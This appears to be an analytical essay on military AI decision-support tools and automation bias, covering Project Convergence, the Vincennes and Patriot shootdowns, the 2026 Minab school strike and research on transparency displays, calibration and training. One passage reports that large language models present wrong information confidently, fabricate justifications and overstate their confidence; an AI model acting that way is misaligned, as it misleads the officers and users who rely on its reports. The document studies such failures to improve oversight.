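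The largest test was Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. It involved about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies. *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) quotes Major General Patrick Ellis, the 4th Infantry Division's commander, calling the system "functional but not optimized". Officials considered the exercise a success, although some hardware had problems in the heat.

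This shows that a division can operate the system in the desert against a determined opposing force, a real achievement for a prototype less than a year old, but it provides much less evidence about coordination. *Army leaders*, a release on DVIDS, the US military's news service, states that NGC2 shortens the time from finding a target to striking it, but gives no figures. In *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, also on DVIDS, an officer says the exercise let the Army evaluate how quickly data moves and how that helps commanders synchronise their actions. Fast data is useful, but it can also overload the approver and cause the ammunition shortage described above. Counts of conflicting orders, waiting times for approval and counts of units that acted on an outdated plan would be better evidence about coordination.

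The exercise also only partly tested coordination between commands. Its simulation team represented the 4th Infantry Division's sister divisions and some of III Armored Corps' forces, according to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. A simulated command may never misread a message or use a tool with different priorities. In June, Williams (2026) reported in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* that connecting two real divisions was still a goal for later in the year.

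The Army is now expanding the system. By September, III Armored Corps was receiving the infrastructure and transport layers but not yet the data and application layers, and the Army planned to start delivering software for the full system to I Corps in October. Ceder (2026) reports contracts worth $93.6 million for companies building applications, in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. More than 60 companies already contribute to NGC2. If each company decides what its application should optimise, the cells could share all their data and still receive conflicting recommendations.

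### Allies and civil agencies

British, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian forces also took part in Capstone 6. DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* presents their participation as a commitment to interoperability, but does not report how much NGC2 data the partners could see. Secrecy rules often limit such access in a coalition, and some partners will have different software or none.

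A partner without access to the tool may receive a recommendation but not the evidence behind it. Suppose the cracked bridge belongs to an allied force whose engineers have marked it as closed in their own system. The American tool still shows it as open, and the allies see only a message telling them to expect forty trucks at 3 a.m. They might assume that the Americans know about the closure and have brought bridging equipment. If the message included the reason for the route and the date of the bridge record, the allies could notice that the record was out of date and correct it.

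A fast planning tempo also makes coordination harder. If the American staff revises its plan every ten minutes and a liaison officer briefs the allies once an hour, the allies can be five revisions behind. The staff could set cutoff times after which it must call the allies before changing anything that affects them. It would lose some speed, but the allies would know which version to act on.

American civil emergency services already have a procedure of this kind in the Incident Command System, which lets agencies that share responsibility for a disaster form a unified command. Their leaders agree on common objectives and one action plan for a set period, often 12 or 24 hours. If a county's evacuation software sent buses along a road that the fire service's software had reserved for fire engines, no single commander might have the authority to overrule either agency. The leaders would have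 to agree which vehicles had priority and enter that decision in both systems. This example is inferred from how unified command works, and only trials in emergency operations centres could show whether agencies can do this under pressure.

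## What happened when crews and staffs misjudged automated systems?

Exercise organisers can plant an error and count who finds it, but investigators of a wartime disaster already know the outcome, so the right decision can look more obvious than it was at the time. Real incidents, however, involve danger, rank and several teams working at once, which most of the experiments lacked. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner although data in their own system contradicted what they believed about it. In 2003 Patriot missile crews accepted wrong classifications and shot down friendly aircraft. In 2026 a US strike hit a school that a target database still listed as a military site.

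### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. They mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

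The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had the data that Aegis recorded, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a transponder code of the kind airliners use, though military aircraft can send such codes too. But in the last minutes, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending. One operator also reported a military code associated with F-14s. The investigators thought the operator had probably picked up that code from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still pointed at the airfield after the airliner had left.

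The investigation supports a narrower claim than Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. They themselves describe Aegis as sorting aircraft into categories such as friend, unknown and hostile, and the ship had classified this one as unknown and assumed hostile. A sailor who read the altitude correctly would have had good reason to doubt that the aircraft was attacking, but he would still have had to work out for himself that it was an airliner.

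The aircraft's altitude was hard to read correctly. The large screens that the captain and senior officers watched did not show it, so an operator at a smaller display had to compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Captain Will Rogers had about four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

Several people could have corrected the mistake. An officer warned aloud that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had judged the aircraft no threat and later wrote that he regretted not pressing Vincennes to identify it again. Some analysts have also proposed that a reused track number added to the confusion. Aegis changed the airliner's original track number to match another ship's, and the old number passed to a distant American aircraft that was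 descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner. This explanation is a later reconstruction, and it does not account for every false report.

People first lost situational awareness by misreading what the aircraft was doing. Fogarty's team attributed this to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit new information to the situation they expect. Coordination then failed because false reports spread through the control room, while the officer's warning and Carlson's judgment had no effect.

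The evidence for a failure of trust is much weaker. The investigation suggests that crew members believed they were reporting what the system showed, not that they saw the climb on their screens and rejected it. This gives little support to Kahn and colleagues' view of the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. The case therefore does not show that crews should trust such systems more. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis, but more trust in the system would not have helped an operator who misread its numbers.

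### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based counterpart to Aegis, was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. In the third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that he mistook for an Iraqi one. His error is not evidence of whether Patriot crews trusted their system too much.

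The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and received no reply. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

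The board found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded one of the codes that might have identified it. The crew had trained mainly to recognise generic threats and had little training on false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew did not have the wider picture of the airspace that a headquarters could have given them. If they had waited a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

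In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board described a chain of human and machine failures and found Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but the board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

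With those numbers, a computer that recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile would raise nine correct alarms and about eight false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles during the same flights, about 99% of the alarms would have been correct. An operator who had learned to trust the computer in drills full of missiles would therefore trust it far too much when almost everything in the sky was friendly, even if the software worked equally well in both settings.

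John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns, put much of the blame on training. He argued that crews had practised set drills when they needed practice at judging ambiguous tracks. Critics cited by Kahn and colleagues say operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". In some of the incidents, an operator mistakenly approved the shot while Patriot was in a mode that required human approval.

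Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. Kahn and colleagues describe its performance in that war as a consistent success, but this was already in dispute. In 1992 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead for only about 9% of engagements, though this does not mean the rest failed. Crews were trusting a record that nobody had established, and because it was a record against missiles, it was little evidence of how well Patriot recognised friendly aircraft.

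All three kinds of failure contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The crew lacked awareness of the friendly traffic around them, they accepted a wrong classification, and poor links between the battery, its headquarters and the aircraft meant that no one corrected them. It is harder to say how much their trust was to blame. Jovchevski and colleagues use the term "automation bias" only when a person could have found the contrary evidence with reasonable effort. This crew had a minute to act, no reply from the aircraft and a partial view of the airspace. A more sceptical crew could have held fire, but only by accepting what looked like a serious risk to their own lives. The Army had much more time to notice that it was training crews for the wrong mix of missiles and aircraft.

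### The same functions under different rules

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis with Patriot because the two systems do nearly the same things, while the Navy and the Army have used them very differently. Both systems offer several levels of automation.

| Who does what | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the aircraft and decides whether to fire | Manual identification | Manual identification |
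| The system identifies the aircraft | Identification doctrine, which applies rules set by the crew | Automatic identification mode |
| The system picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semiautomatic engagement mode |
| The system fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to respond. The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors helped identify each aircraft, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact.

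The same manual then told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if they had little time and no correct IFF reply. So distrust of the equipment did not make the Navy's rules cautious about firing. A crew that thinks IFF often fails should give less weight to a missing reply, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also sends no reply.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry a risk of disaster. The Vincennes disaster and the Patriot shootdowns support that conclusion, but they can't show which approach is safer. They happened 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats, and nobody has published how often Patriot crews rightly trusted an identification or how often Aegis crews rightly overruled one. To compare the two approaches, researchers would need to test similar crews under each, using the same mixture of missiles, fighters and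 airliners.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school's land had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), an elite branch of Iran's military.

Casualty figures differ by source. In July, Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) reported Iranian state media's toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. The same month, SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gave Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, including 120 children. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* put the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New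 report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an interview broadcast in October, cited Drop Site News reporting that at least 156 people had died, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

The Pentagon had still not published its investigation when The Atlantic wrote about secrecy in the war in late November 2026, according to a summary in Wattan News Agency's *أسرار حرب إيران.. ماذا يخفي البنتاغون عن العالم؟*. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that carried out the attack, had appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead the investigation. The general submitted his report in April, according to one source in Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported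 that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the congressional elections at the earliest.

Most of what is publicly known about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and their accounts reached the public through very few newsrooms. The two Los Angeles Times articles and the one in The Straits Times appear to come from Bloomberg's reporting, and Aydogan and SAN both relay a single CNN report, so agreement among these articles is weak confirmation. The evidence that the United States was responsible is stronger. WBOI's broadcast said that NPR had confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry reached that conclusion, although the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

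### The Maven Smart System's part in the campaign

Centcom's main software for planning the strikes was the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision. By 2026, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the software combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a common operational picture. It could also propose which unit should attack a target, with which weapons and from which direction. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the system used language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents, and that it could suggest targets and help staff rank them.

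Software like this makes a very fast campaign possible. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, about 340 a day. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in past conflicts, and that Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

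They also said that the Minab site, still classified as an IRGC facility, went into Maven with other potential targets and was eventually among those recommended for the first day. Somebody had classified the site as military years earlier, when that was apparently true. The site then had to be ranked against other targets, and commanders had to approve the strike. Maven was involved in the ranking, but no public account shows how much of the result came from its calculations and how much from officers who used it to sort a list.

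People supplied the site and its false description, so it would be wrong to say that AI chose the school. AI may still have had a part in the strike. Klare writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list, but in the same passage calls AI's role unclear.

### A correction in the wrong database

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the military's official database for developing targets, so commanders never received the note. Analysts reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody updated its entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' sources.

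Satellite images showed that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Images from December 2025, two months before the attack, showed dozens of people who appeared to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of the CNN report.

The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people to enter updates by hand. The Pentagon is years late in replacing it with a more automated one called MARS. MIDB also contains the no-strike lists of places that US forces must not attack. One missing update could therefore both leave the school marked as a target and keep it off the no-strike list. The second effect is an inference, since no official has described the site's status on that list.

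The analyst had noticed the problem but written it down where the people choosing the target would not see it, as with the engineer patrol's report in the convoy headquarters. An early New York Times account, which the Los Angeles Times summarises, adds that the analyst told one other person. If so, both the software and the people failed to pass the information on.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly set aside

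CNN reported in July that the targeting system did contain warnings about old data. Its three sources said that messages flagged records as years out of date and in need of another check, and that a target with such a warning could go on the list only if a senior officer approved it. Senior commanders gave that approval. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for speed, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

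Analysts had tried to update thousands of records before the war began. According to Antena 3, they started with the targets that commanders expected to hit first, which were mostly mobile ones and sites that seemed most dangerous to US forces. Aydogan notes that this left fixed sites such as the one in Minab largely unverified. It made sense to check missile launchers early because they may have moved since the previous day. But a building can change its use without moving, and ranking targets by danger to US forces leaves out the danger to civilians. A building will also usually still be there the next day, so delaying a strike on one carries less military risk than delaying a strike on a launcher, although the commanders wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

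The military had two further checks that might have caught the error. One was target vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreements about what a site is. Vetting is optional under US doctrine, but one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to the article, Centcom did vet targets before the war, but that does not establish how carefully anyone vetted this one.

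The other check was a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut some of these teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. If a team had ten eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people could spend 48 minutes on each target, while one person could spend less than five. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that no member of the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Because of that decision, a full team might have missed the site too, and the officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

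### Who was supposed to notice?

The first detailed account of the cause came in March from Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials. They said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and publicly available information about the school, and argued that AI would probably not have made the same mistake. A week earlier, The New York Times had reported that officials thought human error was a more likely cause than a fault in new technology.

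In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said that nothing pointed to a fault in its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

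These accounts are compatible. Albergotti's sources explain how the record came to be wrong, while the officials explain why people who used it later did not catch the error. Software can work as its maker intended and still contribute to a disaster if its users misunderstand what it does. But everyone quoted had an interest in the answer, because military officials look better if a vendor's product shares the blame and Palantir looks better if the data was at fault. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell how many people expected Maven to catch old data, or whether any of them handled this target.

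The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is also untested. Software that compared images from different years might well have detected the fence and the playground. Albergotti reports that reviewers could request such a comparison if they saw something odd, and that it is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer with an old image and an old description would have had little reason to request one.

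### The cost of an assumed check

Relying on a check that does not exist is dangerous because officers will take the absence of a warning as good news. Suppose 200 of 1,000 target records are out of date. A working automatic check flags 180 of them, leaving 820 records without a warning, of which 20, or 2.4%, are out of date. Without the check, 20% of the records without a warning are out of date. An officer who wrongly believes that the check is running will therefore underestimate the risk about eightfold.

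Believing that an automatic check exists also changes how much checking people do themselves. If analysts working by hand would find 70% of 200 outdated records, 60 would get through. If they stop checking because a working automatic check has taken over, 20 get through. If they stop because they wrongly believe there is such a check, all 200 get through.

CNN reported that commanders overrode warnings, which complicates this explanation. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in the targeting databases and the staff who expected help from Maven were working at a later stage. Once a senior officer had approved a target despite its warning, staff at later stages may have seen only the approval and assumed that someone had resolved any problem. No public source confirms that this happened at Minab. If it did, poor coordination was partly at fault, because the later staff were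 not told that the officer had accepted the risk.

The other failures at Minab are easier to classify, if the anonymous accounts are accurate. The staff did not know that the building was a school, although an analyst had recorded signs of the change years earlier. Some trusted Maven to do a job that its maker says was never part of its role. The commanders who overrode the warnings made a different kind of mistake. They seem to have understood that the data was old and judged speed worth the risk, so understanding the software correctly would not by itself have stopped them.

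After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for what they missed. Whether they could have caught the Minab error depends on their access to evidence outside the official database, such as the analyst's remark.

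Nobody has published how many of the 13,000 targets were wrongly identified, so Minab cannot show whether Maven made such errors more or less common than in earlier wars. The Pentagon may not have a good count either. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out the final, most thorough stage of damage assessment after a US strike, but sources quoted by KEYT said the Pentagon had not asked it to do so as of early July, more than four months after the school was hit.

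## Which displays, training and procedures help people rely on AI appropriately?

After the Minab strike, Palantir changed its software to flag inconsistent intelligence. A headquarters can also change what its screens show, when officers see a recommendation and how it trains them. These remedies should reduce how much wrong advice people follow without an equal drop in the right advice they follow, since an officer can avoid every bad recommendation by ignoring the software. Few experiments have measured both effects, and most tested one person at a time.

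### Showing plans, reasons and predictions

An officer has little to check a recommendation against if the system shows only a line on a map. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what else software should display, based on Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), they reviewed experiments that used the model.

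At level 1, the software shows its state, goals and plan. For the convoy, the plan would be to leave at two and take the river road. Level 2 adds the software's reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as a bridge limit of 50 tonnes. Level 3 adds predictions and their uncertainty, such as the convoy arriving at six if a three-day-old bridge record is still correct.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model with students directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a top plan and a second choice. Each student completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

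Students were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all three levels. They took no longer, and their workload was no greater. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen, the fullest display again produced the best decisions, but people took longer to make them. A staff using such a display should therefore expect decisions to take somewhat longer.

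The students' stated trust also rose with each level, although the software was wrong just as often. That rise would have been harmful if they had not also become better at rejecting bad plans. They probably improved because they had information the software lacked, and the display showed them what its plan had left out. The software was also wrong 37.5% of the time, which frequently reminded them to check. The experiment does not show whether people would keep reading the extra information if the software were wrong once in 50 missions.

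### One hour of fog

More detail can also make people check recommendations less. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. Software called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour.

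In the first experiment, people had no information of their own about the new route. Giving them the reason reduced complacency and improved their choices without making the work feel harder. People who also saw the age of the information did about as badly as those given no reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that the age was hard to interpret. An hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog is still there or that it has cleared.

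In the second experiment, people had information about both routes. Reasons then helped hardly anyone and seemed to hurt people whose questionnaire answers suggested a tendency towards complacency.

Showing only the age of each record on a headquarters map may not be enough. If a bridge record is labelled "72 hours", the logistics officer still has to work out whether that is too old, whereas "last inspected before the flood" shows why the age matters. The second wording follows from Chen and colleagues' explanation, but the experiments did not test it.

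### Displays of uncertainty

The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. In an experiment with a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad, people understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its behaviour better when they saw its predictions. Showing its uncertainty as well gave no further benefit. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, likewise found that showing uncertainty did not raise trust further. A display that reveals uncertainty should sometimes lower trust, so this result does not by itself count against showing it.

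People may also dislike a display that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a screen for managing unmanned vehicles, found that when the screen showed uncertainty, performance rose but usability appeared to fall. A headquarters that chose software based on officers' preferences could choose the worse version.

Small differences in layout can determine whether people read the information. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing software's confidence in a target's identity on a common operational picture. One put the probabilities in a label beside the symbol, and the other used a dot that revealed them when the user hovered over it. The label produced the highest situational awareness, apparently because users could not miss it. The sample was small, and a map with hundreds of symbols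 might not have room for all the labels.

### When 90% certain means 75%

A confidence score is calibrated if recommendations marked 90% certain are right 90% of the time. If the route system marks 100 recommendations as 90% certain and only 75 are right, an officer who believes the score will expect 10 errors when there are actually 25.

The mistake affects which recommendations he checks. Suppose a call to the engineers takes ten minutes and catches four in five errors, and acting on an error wastes 100 minutes of the headquarters' time. If 10% of the recommendations were wrong, each call would save eight minutes on average, less than the call takes, so he would be right to skip it. With 25% wrong, each call saves 20 minutes on average. By trusting the score and making no calls, he wastes a net ten minutes per recommendation, or about 17 hours over the hundred.

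Correcting the label to 75% would fix the calibration, but he still would not know which 25 recommendations are wrong. A more useful system might mark 60 recommendations as 95% certain, with 57 of them right, and 40 as 45% certain, with 18 right. It would still be right 75 times in 100, but he would know to spend his time on the 40 less certain ones.

Developers can often correct an AI's confidence scores by comparing them with results on cases they have set aside. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had to do this before their experiments because their language model's scores were poorly calibrated. The correction holds only while new cases resemble the ones used to make it.

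A chat assistant can write that it is 90% certain regardless of how often such answers are right. CSET warns that large language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's internal probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before the last stages of training, but less closely afterwards. In a study released the same year, Miao Xiong and colleagues asked several models to state their confidence as a number and found that the models were usually overconfident.

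Developers have since replaced all of these models, and one model's calibration is a poor guide to the next model's. A headquarters would have to test its own tool on questions whose answers it can confirm, and repeat the test after each update. Even a short test can expose a large calibration error. If the answers a tool gave with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, a staff that checked 20 of them would have only about a 4% chance of finding 15 or fewer right.

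### Explanations that persuade

An explanation should help people see when advice is wrong, but it can also just make the advice more convincing. Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had credited explanations with improving people's decisions in tasks where the software alone would have done better than people using it. In one of those studies, people correctly classified 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake without help and 75% with it, while the software scored 87%. Anything that made people agree with the software more often would have raised their scores.

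Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and software were about equally accurate. Their studies used 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the software alone scored 84%. People who saw the software's answer and its confidence scored 89%, higher than either alone. Adding an explanation did not change the score significantly (88%).

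The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the software's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the software was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot its mistakes there. Explanations written by a person did not improve accuracy significantly either.

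The researchers also tried a version that argued for a second answer whenever the software was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain answers, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations can make an AI system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the advice themselves.

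The students in Mercado's experiment may have benefited from reasoning displays because they had outside information to compare with the plan, whereas Bansal's participants had only the same text as the software. If this explains the difference, the most useful explanation for a staff is one that an officer can check against something he knows. For example, a statement that the route depends on a sound bridge might prompt the sergeant who read the patrol's report to speak up, while a statement that the river road is fastest would give him no reason to doubt it.

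### Making people think first

Designers can also change when people see the advice. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three. In one, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

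The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows which ingredient people chose when the AI was wrong.

| When the AI was wrong | Explanation shown at once | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
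| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance a good deal, but people who saw no AI advice still did much better on these questions. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short wait.

People chose the right ingredient on 57% of all questions with a forcing step and 56% without one, so the steps must have slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions was about 67% with a forcing step and 72% without one. Per 100 questions, the steps prevented roughly five mistakes when the AI was wrong and added about four when it was right. That is worthwhile if following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, as it would if the AI recommended crossing a cracked bridge.

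People rated the system as more complex with the forcing steps (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked it slightly less, but that difference was not significant. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a sharper trade-off in earlier work, in which people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. Officers may learn to click through a step that frustrates them.

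Time is a bigger problem for a staff. If an officer handles 24 fire missions an hour and spends two minutes on his own answer before seeing each recommendation, that step would take 48 minutes of the hour. He could use it only for decisions that are hard to reverse or that put people in danger.

A whole cell could take a similar step by discussing the problem before anyone looks at the software's output. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute that in NASA's flight-deck experiments, crews whose electronic checklists included automated cues talked less before deciding than crews with paper checklists. This step might restore some of that conversation, but nobody seems to have tested it with a staff.

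### Accountability for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in a flight simulation in 2000. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were not. This fits Skitka's earlier finding that students who said an aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors.

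People's reliance on AI probably depends in part on what the headquarters holds them accountable for. An officer has a reason to accept recommendations quickly if he must explain every delay, or if he must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one.

A headquarters could avoid this by reviewing a random sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations. Whatever the result was, reviewers would ask what evidence the officer had at the time and whether he looked at it. Officers would need time to write down their reasons, and reviewers would need time to read them. The student experiment cannot show whether such reviews would work in a hierarchy, where an officer may learn to give the reasons his commander wants to hear.

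### Training with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. During training, some people saw the aid fail on rare occasions, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen failures later checked the aid's output more, although the training did not eliminate complacency.

Experiencing an aid's failures in training may help people only with the kind of failure they met. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the rest only heard that failures might occur. The first group later made fewer omission errors than the second, but checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully and made as many commission errors.

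This suggests that leaving out a warning in a staff exercise will not teach officers to question a bad route, so the exercise would need to include both kinds of error. Even then, the training is unlikely to eliminate automation bias, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The small experiments are consistent with this, because training reduced some errors but did not eliminate them.

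Organisers have to plant failures in exercises because good software may not produce any. If a system is wrong in one of every 50 recommendations on average, a staff that sees 40 recommendations in an exercise has a 45% chance of seeing no errors. But if organisers plant eight errors in those 40, officers may leave believing that the system is wrong 20% of the time and reject good advice later. Organisers could reduce this risk by telling officers afterwards how often the system normally fails and in which conditions. Patriot drills distorted crews' expectations in the opposite direction because they contained far too few friendly aircraft.

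### Practice without the tool

Staffs also need to be able to work when the software is unavailable. Hay compares this to practising with a map and compass in case GPS fails, and argues that constant use of AI could erode soldiers' judgment. He does not measure skill loss in soldiers, and most of the evidence comes from elsewhere.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres began using AI to find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so differences in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

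Software can also stop people from learning a skill. In a randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chat version did better during practice, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than those who had practised without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. A staff tool could similarly prompt a new plans officer to propose a route before showing its own.

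None of this shows how often a staff should plan by hand. Regular exercises without the tool would take time, but they would show how well the staff performs unaided. Without that baseline, a headquarters can't tell whether the software is improving its decisions or its officers' skills are declining.

### Responsible-AI officers and incident records

A single unit may see too few failures to learn from them. CSET proposes that each military unit appoint a responsible-AI officer to teach people about the systems, pass on new information and report problems to a higher authority. The officer would also record software flaws and users' mistakes, much as safety officers record accidents. CSET also proposes that operators qualify on the systems they use, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and that units renew their certification regularly. Commanders would decide in advance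 when and where staffs may use each tool.

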